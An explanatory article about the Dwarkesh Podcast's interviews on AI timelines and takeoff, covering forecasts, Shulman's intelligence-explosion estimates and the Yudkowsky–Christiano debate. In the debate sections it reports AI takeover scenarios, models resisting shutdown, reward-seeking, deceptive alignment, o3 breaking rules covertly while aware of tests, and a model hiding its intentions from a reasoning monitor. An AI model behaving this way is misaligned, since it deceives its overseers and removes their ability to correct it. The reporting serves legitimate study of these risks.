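# The Dwarkesh Podcast and its interviews on AI timelines and takeoff

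## The podcast, its host and the terms its guests argue in

The Dwarkesh Podcast is a long-form interview show that Dwarkesh Patel, a writer in San Francisco, has run since 2020. Patel talks to AI researchers, company heads, economists and historians. Since 2023 many of these conversations have been about when AI will match people at mental work, and how quickly it will improve after that. Patel also argues for his own views on these questions. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible, as he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

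### Origins and format

Patel came to the United States from India at about age eight. His father, a doctor, held a work visa that required proof that no local candidate could fill the job, so the family lived in North Dakota, West Virginia, Maryland and West Texas. Without a green card by 21, Patel would have lost his place in the queue for permanent residence. He recalled in the 2024 episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner* that he had expected to spend his life as a programmer on a visa that ruled out starting a company. The pandemic shortened the backlog, and his green card arrived a few months before his 21st birthday. He doubts there would have been a podcast without it.

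Dwarkesh Patel recorded the first episode in 2020 in his dorm room at the University of Texas at Austin, where he was studying computer science. He was 19 and bored with online classes. He had emailed Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, about three of Caplan's books, and Caplan became the first guest. Caplan's *My Dwarkesh Story* quotes this account from a New York Times profile, and *Dwarkesh!* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, confirms the George Mason part. Patel called the show The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century dinner club in Birmingham, England.

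For some time the podcast was barely a job. Patel graduated in December 2021, according to a profile by Mercury, a financial company that has also sponsored the show. Anil Varanasi, who co-founded the networking firm Meter, asked what six months of full-time podcasting would cost. Patel, then living with his parents, said $10,000, and Varanasi paid it. Small grants followed from the Future Fund, a philanthropic body, and Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. In the podcast's August 2024 progress update, Patel wrote that for two years he had always been two months from quitting. He had moved to San Francisco to found a start-up, and was building demos on OpenAI's models between interviews.

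Many of Patel's early guests were economists he had met through Caplan. AI became central to the podcast in 2023, as language models improved. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and GPT-4 followed in March. By the end of June, Patel had released a two-part, eight-hour conversation about AI improving itself and a written reply to the investor Marc Andreessen, which Patel's *Essays* page dates to 13 June. He told TIME in 2024 that he found AI "the most multidisciplinary and intellectually stimulating topic" because every other subject was relevant to it.

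Most episodes last one to three hours, and some are much longer. Patel publishes audio, usually video, and a transcript divided into timed chapters, and he reads the advertisements himself. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, did not want to reveal voice or face, so that episode is a re-enactment. Branwen's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* contains an annotated transcript. The podcast still covers a mix of subjects after its turn to AI. Between 11 August and 13 November 2026, its feed carried eleven items. Five were conversations with people who work on or study AI, one was a tour of an Intel chip factory, and three were Patel's own essays, read aloud or filmed. The other two were interviews with Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, and Si Sheppard, a military historian, who discussed the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas. Patel related the conquest to AI, introducing it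 as a precedent for a small, better-equipped and poorly understood force taking over a much larger society.

In 2025 Stripe Press published *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, which Patel wrote with Gavin Leech, the podcast's former head of research. The book arranges interviews with about eighteen guests by topic. According to Stripe Press' *The Scaling Era* page, the guests include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The last and shortest chapter collects their forecasts for human-level AI. Arena Magazine's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* points out a footnote to that chapter's title in which Patel and Leech warn that every interviewee defines human-level AI differently.

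### How a language model comes to be

The guests seldom explain how developers build a model. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet, and predicts the next one at each step. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the next prediction slightly better. In Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, an interview on another podcast, Patel repeated Sutskever's description of this text as the fossil fuel of AI. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told Patel that people underrate what a model learns from prediction. On this view, a model has to form some internal picture of how the world works to predict well. Later guests disagree about how much of that picture it forms.

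Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training. The model attempts a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a successful attempt. Success can mean that human raters preferred the answer, which is how developers turned raw text predictors into usable chatbots. It can also mean that a computer verified the answer. Mathematics and coding are especially suited to automatic checking, since a program, for example, either passes its tests or fails them. Guests call such fields verifiable domains. Aschenbrenner compared pre-training to a lecture in which the words fly past, and reinforcement learning to working through hard textbook problems, failing several times and then seeing why a method works. The comparison fits mathematics well, but it leaves open where the reward would come from in jobs where nobody can mark the answer quickly.

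The developer then releases the model, usually with its weights fixed. Continual learning is an AI system's ability to pick up lasting skills from its own work after its main training ends, much as a new employee gets better over months on the job.

Scaling means making models better by training them with more computing power ("compute") and more data. Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that the compute behind the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for almost a decade. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so that rate is a little over threefold a year, or a hundredfold every four years.

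Effective compute measures computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, their effective compute doubles even if their hardware stays the same. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Carl Shulman, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave Patel three growth rates from the research group Epoch. Spending on training was doubling about every six months, hardware efficiency about every two years, and algorithmic efficiency in less than a year. Over one year, spending contributes a factor of 4, hardware about 1.4 and algorithms at least 2, which multiply to a more than elevenfold increase in effective compute.

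Spending and hardware alone would give nearly sixfold growth a year, well above Aschenbrenner's threefold. This is partly because Shulman's spending figure described a recent burst, while Aschenbrenner's described a long trend. Shulman warned that the contribution of algorithms is hard to isolate, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

### What the guests are forecasting

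AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do, though the exact definition varies from guest to guest. In *Will scaling work?*, a Dwarkesh Podcast essay from December 2023, Patel meant AI that could automate most cognitive labour and speed up further AI progress. Aschenbrenner pictured a "drop-in remote worker", a system that joins video calls, takes on a project, writes a first draft and revises it after comments. Neither definition requires physical work, such as mending a roof. Superintelligence is a higher standard, since a system could replace the average office worker and still fall short of the best chemist or trial lawyer.

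A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach one of these levels. Guests often give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, but a median doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil also gives a chance of around 20% that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029. A forecaster can consistently hold both views if their expectations are spread over several decades.

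Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Some guests expect it to last months and others decades, mostly because they disagree about the intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, most of which people do now. A company with twice as many computers can then run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers find ways to get more work out of the same computers, which has the same effect as adding researchers, so the next improvement comes sooner. In recent episodes, this loop is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

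Shulman thought software would be the fastest part of the loop. A better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards, whereas a better algorithm can run immediately on every chip a company already owns. Erdil described the purest case, the "software-only singularity", to Patel. In this scenario, the stock of chips and real-world data hardly changes, but AI researchers use it so much more efficiently that ten years of progress fit into something like six months. This might not happen if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, or if progress depends on something that AI researchers cannot produce for themselves, such as new chip factories or data from human experts. Patel long thought that computing power and expert data would hold progress back.

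### Arrival, speed and safety

Guests easily shift between three separate questions: when human-level AI will arrive, how fast progress will go afterwards, and whether the result will be safe. A clear example comes in the first minutes of the Erdil episode of 27 November 2026, which also featured Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, and suggested that he and Erdil disagreed mainly about timelines. Asked why superintelligence was unlikely to come soon, Erdil answered with a point about speed, that the evidence for a software-only singularity was too thin. Kokotajlo began by rejecting the introduction and made a conditional claim about safety, that people would probably lose control of AI unless its developers slowed down substantially.

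Alignment, the technical side of AI safety, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The most extreme failure would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. A fast takeoff leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes, but its speed does not determine whether there will be any. Shulman's estimate of the danger, for instance, depended on whether developers had aligned their systems before the intelligence explosion began.

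A late arrival does not imply a slow takeoff either. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, appeared in August 2026 and gave a median of 2031 for the automation of AI research, four years after Kokotajlo's most likely date. Greenblatt nonetheless argued that the year after AGI could plausibly bring as much progress as the previous six years. Someone with a median of 2045 could make the same argument, because it depends on what automated researchers could do once they exist. Someone could also expect AGI in 2028 followed by decades of gradual change, if factories and experiments limit the speed of progress.

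### The main AI episodes and essays

- 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, in separate interviews, on AI catastrophe; Dario Amodei's first interview, on scaling and alignment.
- 14 June 2023: *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, on the intelligence explosion. Patel's second part, on AI takeover, followed that month.
- 26 December 2023: *Will scaling work?*, Patel's essay, written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic.
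- April 2024: Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta.
- 4 June 2024: *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, on AGI by 2027 and the race with China, at four and a half hours.
- 3 April 2025: Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, on AI 2027, their month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion.
- 2025: *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.
- Mid-2025: *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay by Patel.
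- Autumn 2025: Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, in separate interviews, on what language models lack.
- 17 October 2025: *Andrej Karpathy*, subtitled "AGI is still a decade away".
- December 2025: *Thoughts on AI progress*, an essay by Patel.
- 4 June 2026: Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, on the economics of AGI.
- 11 August 2026: Ryan Greenblatt, on what follows the automation of AI research.
- 25 August 2026: *Dylan Patel*, on who will control the world's computing power.
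- 1 September 2026: Ajeya Cotra, on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents.
- 11 September 2026: John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, on how close recursive self-improvement is.
- 17 September 2026: *Noam Brown*, on teams of AI agents, mathematics and alignment.
- 13 November 2026: *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel's essay on superintelligence by 2030.
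- 16 November 2026: *Paul Christiano*, a return visit, on the chance of AI that could overthrow a government within a year.
- 24 November 2026: *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel's answers to critics of the essay.
- 27 November 2026: Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, on what to do next.

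## Yudkowsky and Christiano on AI catastrophe, 2023

Patel interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in spring 2023, the day after Time published his article calling for a halt to large AI training runs. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had worked on the alignment problem since 2001, expected that building AI smarter than people would kill everyone. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (31 October 2023), Patel put many of the same questions to Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and now ran the Alignment Research Center, a small research group. Christiano also feared an AI takeover, but he expected a slower, messier process with more chances to intervene.

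### Yudkowsky's case

A language model learns to predict text by millions of people, and Patel assumed that this would give it something like human psychology. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actor, who can play a vampire slayer without becoming one. He argued that good prediction requires switching quickly between all the people who might be writing, which a system that had turned into one of them would do badly. The predictor also needs at least as much ability as the person it predicts. A model that could accurately continue Yudkowsky's own writing would have to be able to plan, persuade and notice flaws in its own thinking. He saw no reason to trust that it would use those abilities only for imitation.

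He then drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented ice cream and condoms. Their desires had gone along with reproduction in their ancestral environment, but as they grew more capable they found ways to satisfy them without reproducing. Training, he argued, would likewise give an AI drives that matched its reward during training but diverged from it once the system had more options. In his view, very few of those drives would be best served by a world with people in it, and almost any of them would be easier to satisfy with more power.

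Engineers usually discover such problems by watching things fail. Yudkowsky objected that researchers can safely test an alignment method only on a system too weak to kill them, but need to know how it works on a system that is strong enough. The method can pass every test on weak systems, then fail once on a stronger one and leave nobody alive to correct it. He also thought interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, was falling behind. Researchers were studying models smaller than GPT-2 when GPT-4 was already in use.

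Yudkowsky called alignment research the nightmare application of AI because it requires a grasp of AI design, human psychology and computer security, the same skills a system would need to deceive its supervisors. People can check a predicted protein structure in a laboratory, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that a method will control a superintelligence. He pointed out that the effective altruism movement had spent ten years unable to decide whether he or Christiano was right, even though both were honest humans.

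Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop AI development and put their effort into making people smarter, so that enhanced humans could solve alignment. He gave this more than a 1% chance of being technically feasible, perhaps more than 10%, if humanity went about it the right way. He put humanity's chance of survival near zero partly for political reasons, since he did not expect anyone to try.

### Patel's objections

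Patel answered the evolution argument by pointing out that most people still want children and have them. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had yet offered them a more attractive alternative. He thought most parents would agree to replace their children's DNA with some other material if it made the children healthier and brighter, once doing so seemed normal. Patel said he would accept but doubted that most people would. They were predicting choices in a situation nobody has faced, so the exchange settled little. Patel's evidence does show that capable minds can stay close to their original drives for a long time, but it's less reassuring about a system whose designers are trying to give it many more options.

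Patel then argued that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so an AI could propose an alignment scheme and the whole world could look for flaws. Yudkowsky replied that the field already worked this way and had mostly failed to reach agreement in 20 years. He added that if people rewarded the proposals they found convincing, they would train the system to convince them. Patel suggested asking for a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky answered that stating the right theorem would be nearly the whole problem, and that if the AI supplied the theorem too, people would have to trust its account of what the theorem meant.

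Patel also raised the example of Robert Oppenheimer, a brilliant man who built the atomic bomb as asked and did not use his position to seize power. Yudkowsky said Oppenheimer never had that option, because nobody can design a bomb that destroys the world and gives its designer the moon. But an AI asked to design another AI, he argued, might build in something for itself.

Another source of hope was that models produce their reasoning one word at a time, where people can read it. Yudkowsky dismissed this at first, since each word still comes from an opaque calculation. He argued that a model that predicts people who plan must be able to plan internally, whether or not it writes anything down. But he added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had funded a project to encourage models to think aloud, because it saw a little hope in the approach.

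Patel expected a serious accident, an AI Hiroshima, to frighten governments into acting before a final catastrophe. Yudkowsky compared AI to nuclear weapons that produce more gold as they get larger, until one ignites the atmosphere at a size nobody can calculate in advance. He thought governments would not understand which steps led from a small AI accident to that catastrophe, although they had understood which steps led to nuclear war.

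Patel's most persistent complaint was that Yudkowsky's theory predicted the end of the world and almost nothing before it. He compared this to an economist foreseeing the collapse of civilisation but being unable to say what will happen to the economy in the meantime. Yudkowsky said endpoints are often easier to predict than paths, and that someone who gives a lottery ticket a 50% chance because it either wins or loses has chosen the wrong set of possibilities. This reasoning works for lotteries because everyone knows how many tickets there are, but the share of good AI outcomes was in dispute, and the analogy assumes it is tiny.

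Yudkowsky conceded one way he could be wrong, which was that training on human feedback might work well enough if careful people ran it, selected for kindness and valid argument, and did not push the system too far. He described this as close to his own hopes from 2003, but he did not expect the existing companies to manage it.

### Christiano on losing control gradually

In the catastrophe Christiano considers typical, companies and governments give AI systems more work because the systems are useful. AI-run businesses trade mainly with each other. AI systems write code that people can't follow, and eventually AI systems fight wars. People can see whether a system made money and can train it on that result, but they no longer understand its decisions. He told Patel that this loss of understanding would be plain to everyone as it happened. The failure could still be abrupt. Something obviously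 bad would happen, and people would either use it to correct the systems or find that they couldn't.

Christiano thought AI would eventually be able to prevent people from switching it off, but that competition would stop them from doing so much sooner. A country that depends on a robot army for its defence, for example, can't disarm in the middle of a war. Governments that refuse to let AI run weapons also take a risk, because an escaped system without that restriction gains an advantage that grows as AI improves. He expected such a system to have human helpers, some fooled or coerced and others willing to take the chance.

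Christiano described two ways in which training could produce such systems. A model rewarded for pleasing its raters might learn to pursue the reward itself, and then find that it can get the most reward by seizing control of the rating process. Or a model with some unrelated aim might behave well during training because it understands what training is for, and stop behaving well once it is deployed. Christiano thought researchers could already get GPT-4 to show weak examples of reward-seeking. He would not put the chance of the deceptive behavior appearing in GPT-5, which did not yet exist, below one in a thousand.

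Unlike Yudkowsky, Christiano gave only even odds that a takeover would kill people. He said AI systems could take nearly everything and leave humans powerless without killing most of them, and keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the systems' resources. Their motives would probably be complicated and might include a mild preference against murder. He also argued that an AI could not be sure it wasn't in a simulation run by humans who had kept control and wanted to reward the systems that would have spared them. If sparing people takes a billionth of what the AI has, even a small chance of such a reward makes it worthwhile.

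### Christiano's odds and dates

Patel's episode notes give Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 but omit the event he was forecasting, which was AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. Christiano took this to mean roughly a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that falls on Earth, a far higher bar than AGI. He thought the 2030 date would be possible only if AI were doing human jobs within about three or four years.

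| Christiano's figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | AI that could build a Dyson sphere |
| About 50% | An AI takeover, if it happened, would kill people |
| About 50% | An intelligence explosion from better software alone is possible |
| 10–20% | His own research project succeeds completely |

Christiano said his forecasts were old numbers that he had not revisited for six to nine months. The 40% probably dated from before GPT-4, and when he worked through his current beliefs aloud, he got about 60%. In 2019 he had forecast 10% by 2030 and 25–30% by 2040. The conversation contains no figure for the overall chance of a takeover.

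Christiano was uncertain because there was no trend linking better text prediction to useful work. He gave a model trained with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute even odds of being as capable as a person in the ways that matter, and even odds again of fitting into jobs without much extra data and reorganisation. One reason for doubt was the length of real tasks. A model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but a month-long job provides only one result a month, so the cost of training a model on a task might rise in proportion to its length.

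### Safety policies and alignment research

Christiano was urging AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company names the dangers it is worried about and the tests that would reveal them. It sets the results that would count as a warning and commits to protections for each level of ability. If the protections aren't ready, it pauses. Anthropic had already published one, and Christiano was a member of the trust that would eventually choose most of the company's board. He thought that GPT-4 posed little catastrophic risk and that the most important thing was to notice when this stopped being true.

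Patel asked whether the policies would only slow down the most careful companies. Christiano accepted that a company might take larger risks than it wanted because others were behaving worse. But he thought published standards would still show how developers differed and give regulators something to copy. That would help, though governments would still have to deal with the race between companies. Patel also worried that announcing a dangerous capability would let thieves know what to steal. Christiano answered that companies should secure their models before reaching that level, and did not have to announce what they had built.

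Christiano wanted two kinds of evidence before a company widely released a human-level system. First, the company should test the system in many situations where it could do harm, and show that the system could not tell those tests from real use. He expected such tests to stop working at some level of ability, though he didn't know which. Second, researchers should try to create the feared failures on purpose. They might train a model to want paperclips, teach it how its training works, and then train it to produce apples. If it went back to paperclips whenever it believed training was over, they would have an example of deception on which to test their remedies.

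Christiano's own research was more ambitious. If a model never did anything violent in training, he wanted a formal explanation of why, derived step by step from the model's weights, like a mathematical proof but with looser standards. The explanation might be as large as the model and mean nothing to a human reader. If the model avoided violence because it recognised it was being watched, the explanation would depend on that fact. An automatic check could then raise an alarm in deployment as soon as the fact no longer held, even if the model's behaviour still looked normal. Christiano thought the most likely obstacle was that no such notion of explanation exists, or that it is too hard to find.

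Patel also pressed Christiano on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on raters' preferences used in ChatGPT. Christiano had led its development at OpenAI. He described it as a simple idea that others would have reached anyway, so his work mostly brought it forward. He guessed that the rush of attention after ChatGPT was slightly harmful because it sped up AI, though it also got governments talking earlier. Overall, he thought alignment work reduced the risk of takeover more than enough to justify the acceleration. He said RLHF corrected crude failures but left most of the ones that worried the field.

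### Where they part

**Speed of takeoff.** Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap once AI could design better AI than people can, although he admitted models had stayed near human level for longer than he had expected. Christiano thought a software-only explosion depended on whether each doubling of research effort at least doubled the output of the AI researchers. He suspected that past progress overstated the return on research effort, because much of it came from learning to use ever larger computers. He expected a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did, but still one that took only a couple of years.

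Yudkowsky and Christiano had found one concrete prediction to disagree about. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard, each solving five of the six problems. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, which is modest evidence. It shows that abilities can arrive earlier than a careful forecaster expects, but is little help in judging whether AI research compounds.

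**Whether good behaviour generalises.** Yudkowsky thought training would make a model seem pleasant while something different lay underneath. Christiano thought that could happen, but that better methods might prevent it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model trained on coding tasks that it could cheat at. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage code and feign good behaviour. Standard RLHF made it behave well in conversations, but the misconduct continued in longer tasks where it acted on its own. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how far training generalises. But more varied safety training helped, as did telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. Christiano hoped that producing failures in the laboratory would lead to this sort of progress.

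Both men expected smaller failures before a catastrophe. Christiano thought people might learn enough from them, and Yudkowsky did not. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) measured how often OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules in tests. Additional training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced the misconduct. The tests gave an early warning, as Christiano hoped. However, the weaker evidence that the training worked lends some support to Yudkowsky's view, because a model that recognises tests undermines the first of Christiano's two kinds of evidence.

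**AI checking AI.** Christiano was fairly optimistic about automating interpretability. He thought people could more likely than not catch an AI lying, because they could rewind it, question a million copies and look inside each one. He made an exception for systems that training had selected for lying well. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read a stronger model's written reasoning, and GPT-4o was good at spotting when that model cheated on coding tasks. After heavy training against the monitor, the stronger model hid its intentions and kept cheating. The result supports Christiano's view, including his exception, and gives some support to Patel's argument about readable reasoning. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's harder case, in which the AI proposes a way to align its successor and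 people have to judge whether it will work.

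## Carl Shulman's model of an intelligence explosion, June 2023

Christiano asked whether returns on research effort are high enough to keep a software-only explosion going. Carl Shulman had tried to put numbers on this in June 2023, in an eight-hour conversation with Patel. Patel released a little under six hours of it and wrote that no part of his worldview was the same afterwards.

### Research input and research output

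Improvements to a technology usually get harder to find, so an intelligence explosion might soon stall for lack of new ideas. To estimate how much harder they get, Shulman compared the growth in a field's output with the growth in the workforce needed to produce it.

His clearest data came from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), covers the industry from 1971 to 2014. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout, but by the end that pace required 18 times as much research effort. The paper presents this as a sharp fall in research productivity. Shulman pointed out that the computing power a dollar could buy had meanwhile risen about a millionfold.

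A millionfold increase in computing power is about 19.9 doublings, and an 18-fold increase in labour is about 4.2, so computing power doubled about 4.8 times for every doubling of labour. Shulman told Patel the figure was four to five.

If AI does the research, each doubling of compute also doubles the workforce. An 18-fold rise in difficulty, spread evenly over 19.9 doublings, is about 16% per doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 1.16 times as much work as the last but has twice as many workers, so it finishes in about 0.58 times as long. If one doubling took two years, the next would take 14 months and the one after that eight months. Shulman didn't give the 16% or the 0.58, but they follow from his figures.

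The data are rougher than this arithmetic suggests. Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which spending they counted across the industry, which would give between 6.6 and 4.2 doublings of compute per doubling of labour. All of these are far above one, the point at which a growing AI workforce would only just keep up with the growing difficulty of research.

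The pace is less certain. The 0.58 figure is based on the assumption that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, with no duplicated work. If doubling the workforce raised the rate of discovery by only 68%, a case that Bloom and colleagues also considered, progress would still accelerate, but more gradually, with each doubling taking about two-thirds as long as the last.

The argument also assumes that AI can fully replace human researchers and that no other input runs short. Research spending in the chip industry paid for equipment as well as people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that counting both kinds of spending makes the returns look higher than they would be for labour alone. Doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the number of laboratories or chip factories. Shulman accepted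 that any input that didn't keep up would eventually become a bottleneck.

### From chips to software

Shulman used chips as his example because the data were good, but he expected software to lead, since its gains take effect at once. In 2023 he put the doubling time for software at about eight months. He cited research by Tamay Besiroglu, according to which the number of people working on software was doubling only every several years.

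He guessed that each doubling of software efficiency would take 25–35% more effort than the one before. If the workforce also doubled, the next doubling would take 62–68% as long as the last. In terms of the chip example, this is 2.3 to 3.1 doublings of output per doubling of effort. He expected the doubling time to fall from eight months to four, then two, and to be approaching one by the time AI was broadly at human level.

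This would continue until AI researchers ran out of ways to improve software on the available hardware. Shulman thought the systems would be "wildly super intelligent" by then, even if their skills were all of kinds that people have, because they would have far more training, work faster and be able to copy themselves. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains would remain once AI had automated the research. At the recent rate of growth in effective compute, about tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

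### Later estimates of the returns

Economists call the ratio in Shulman's argument the returns to research effort, or r. The usual model is:

growth rate of software quality = constant × (research labour)^λ ÷ (software quality)^β

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI supplies all the labour, labour grows in proportion to software quality. Growth then speeds up if r, defined as λ ÷ β, is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the explosion is not sustained.

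Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, lower than Shulman's guess but still above the threshold of 1. The uncertainty is large, and language models were the only field whose whole 90% range, from about 1.1 to 3.2, was above the threshold.

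Using the averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculated that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. With Shulman's software figures and the same starting point, progress would reach that speed in about a year.

The 17-month figure depends on an average λ of 1.4, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. That is hard to reconcile with economists' usual expectation that researchers will duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

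Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that papers are also a poor measure of effort. For instance, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. A more serious problem, which Shulman had warned about, is that growing computing power may have made some of the software gains possible. In that case, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

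### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and in a software-only explosion they would have to test them on roughly the chips they started with. In 2023, Shulman said that DeepMind had until recently spent more on salaries than on computing for experiments, though the balance was shifting. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill guessed that computing took 59–75% of research spending at the leading companies.

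They also estimated returns from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget, without relying on papers, and got an r just under 1. They then considered the case where labour grows but computing power for experiments does not. If computing accounts for two-thirds of the research input, only the remaining third grows, which cuts every estimate of r to about a third of its value.

| Estimate | Doublings of output per doubling of research effort (r) |
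|---|---|
| Shulman, chips | about 4.8 |
| Shulman, software | about 2.3–3.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from published papers | 1.2–1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's staff and computing | just under 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, with computing for experiments held fixed | about 0.3–0.6 |

The last row would rule out a software-only explosion, but it assumes that labour and computing keep fixed shares in research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily one can replace the other, using data on wages, chip prices, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when two inputs can largely replace each other and near 0 when each is useless without more of the other.

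One version of their model gave 2.58 and another gave roughly 0. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought far more of it per employee, so computing looks like a good substitute for people. But the largest models had also grown, so an experiment close to that size had become more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them. We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and the researchers had to guess that research always used a third as much computing as training.

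The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Shulman told Patel that AIs doing research would rely more on small networks and small problems, and hope that the results carried over. People already do this to some extent. Unless the AIs were better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, the bottleneck would remain, because even small experiments would have to grow in proportion to the largest models.

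A bottleneck could still leave room for a large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applied a formula that economists use to argue for a bottleneck and calculated that unlimited superintelligent researchers would still speed up software progress about 30 times. That is two and a half years of progress at today's pace every month. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns could be high enough for runaway growth, and that people should prepare for it even though the evidence is inconclusive, which seems right. The later research supports Shulman's claim that harder problems alone need not stop the loop, but gives much less reason to think that no other constraint will stop it.

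Training time could also constrain growth. If every doubling took 0.58 times as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into about 2.4 times the length of the first. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of growth is possible only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Unless developers find a way to avoid long training runs, growth would have to depart from Shulman's curve, though it could still be very fast.

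Ord also points out that these models describe more AI labour, not smarter AI. Shulman called the picture of a growing AI population a lower bound, because developers would use some of the extra computing to build larger, more capable models. More capable models could make research faster than the equations predict, but nobody has a good way to convert intelligence into a number of researchers.

### Why it would start before human-level AI

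Patel asked when the feedback loop would begin, since programmers were already using AI tools. Shulman answered that it depended on the size of AI's contribution. A fax machine that makes office staff 0.1% more productive also helps its manufacturer a little but does not cause explosive growth. He would look for the point at which AI contributed about as much to AI research as people did, raising their productivity by 50–100%. That could cut the doubling time for software from eight months to four, and the resulting better systems would contribute even more.

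AI could reach that point despite serious weaknesses, because it is cheap enough to do work that would be too expensive to give to people. A developer can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. AI can also write millions of programming exercises at the right difficulty, with automatic tests, and train on them, whereas no company would pay its engineers to write exercises on that scale.

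Shulman thought the explosion would be well under way by the time AI matched people at everything. Chip factories were making tens of millions of advanced processors a year. If each one ran all week at the level of the best experts, doing the work of 40 people, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Chan and colleagues later estimated that OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than current models.

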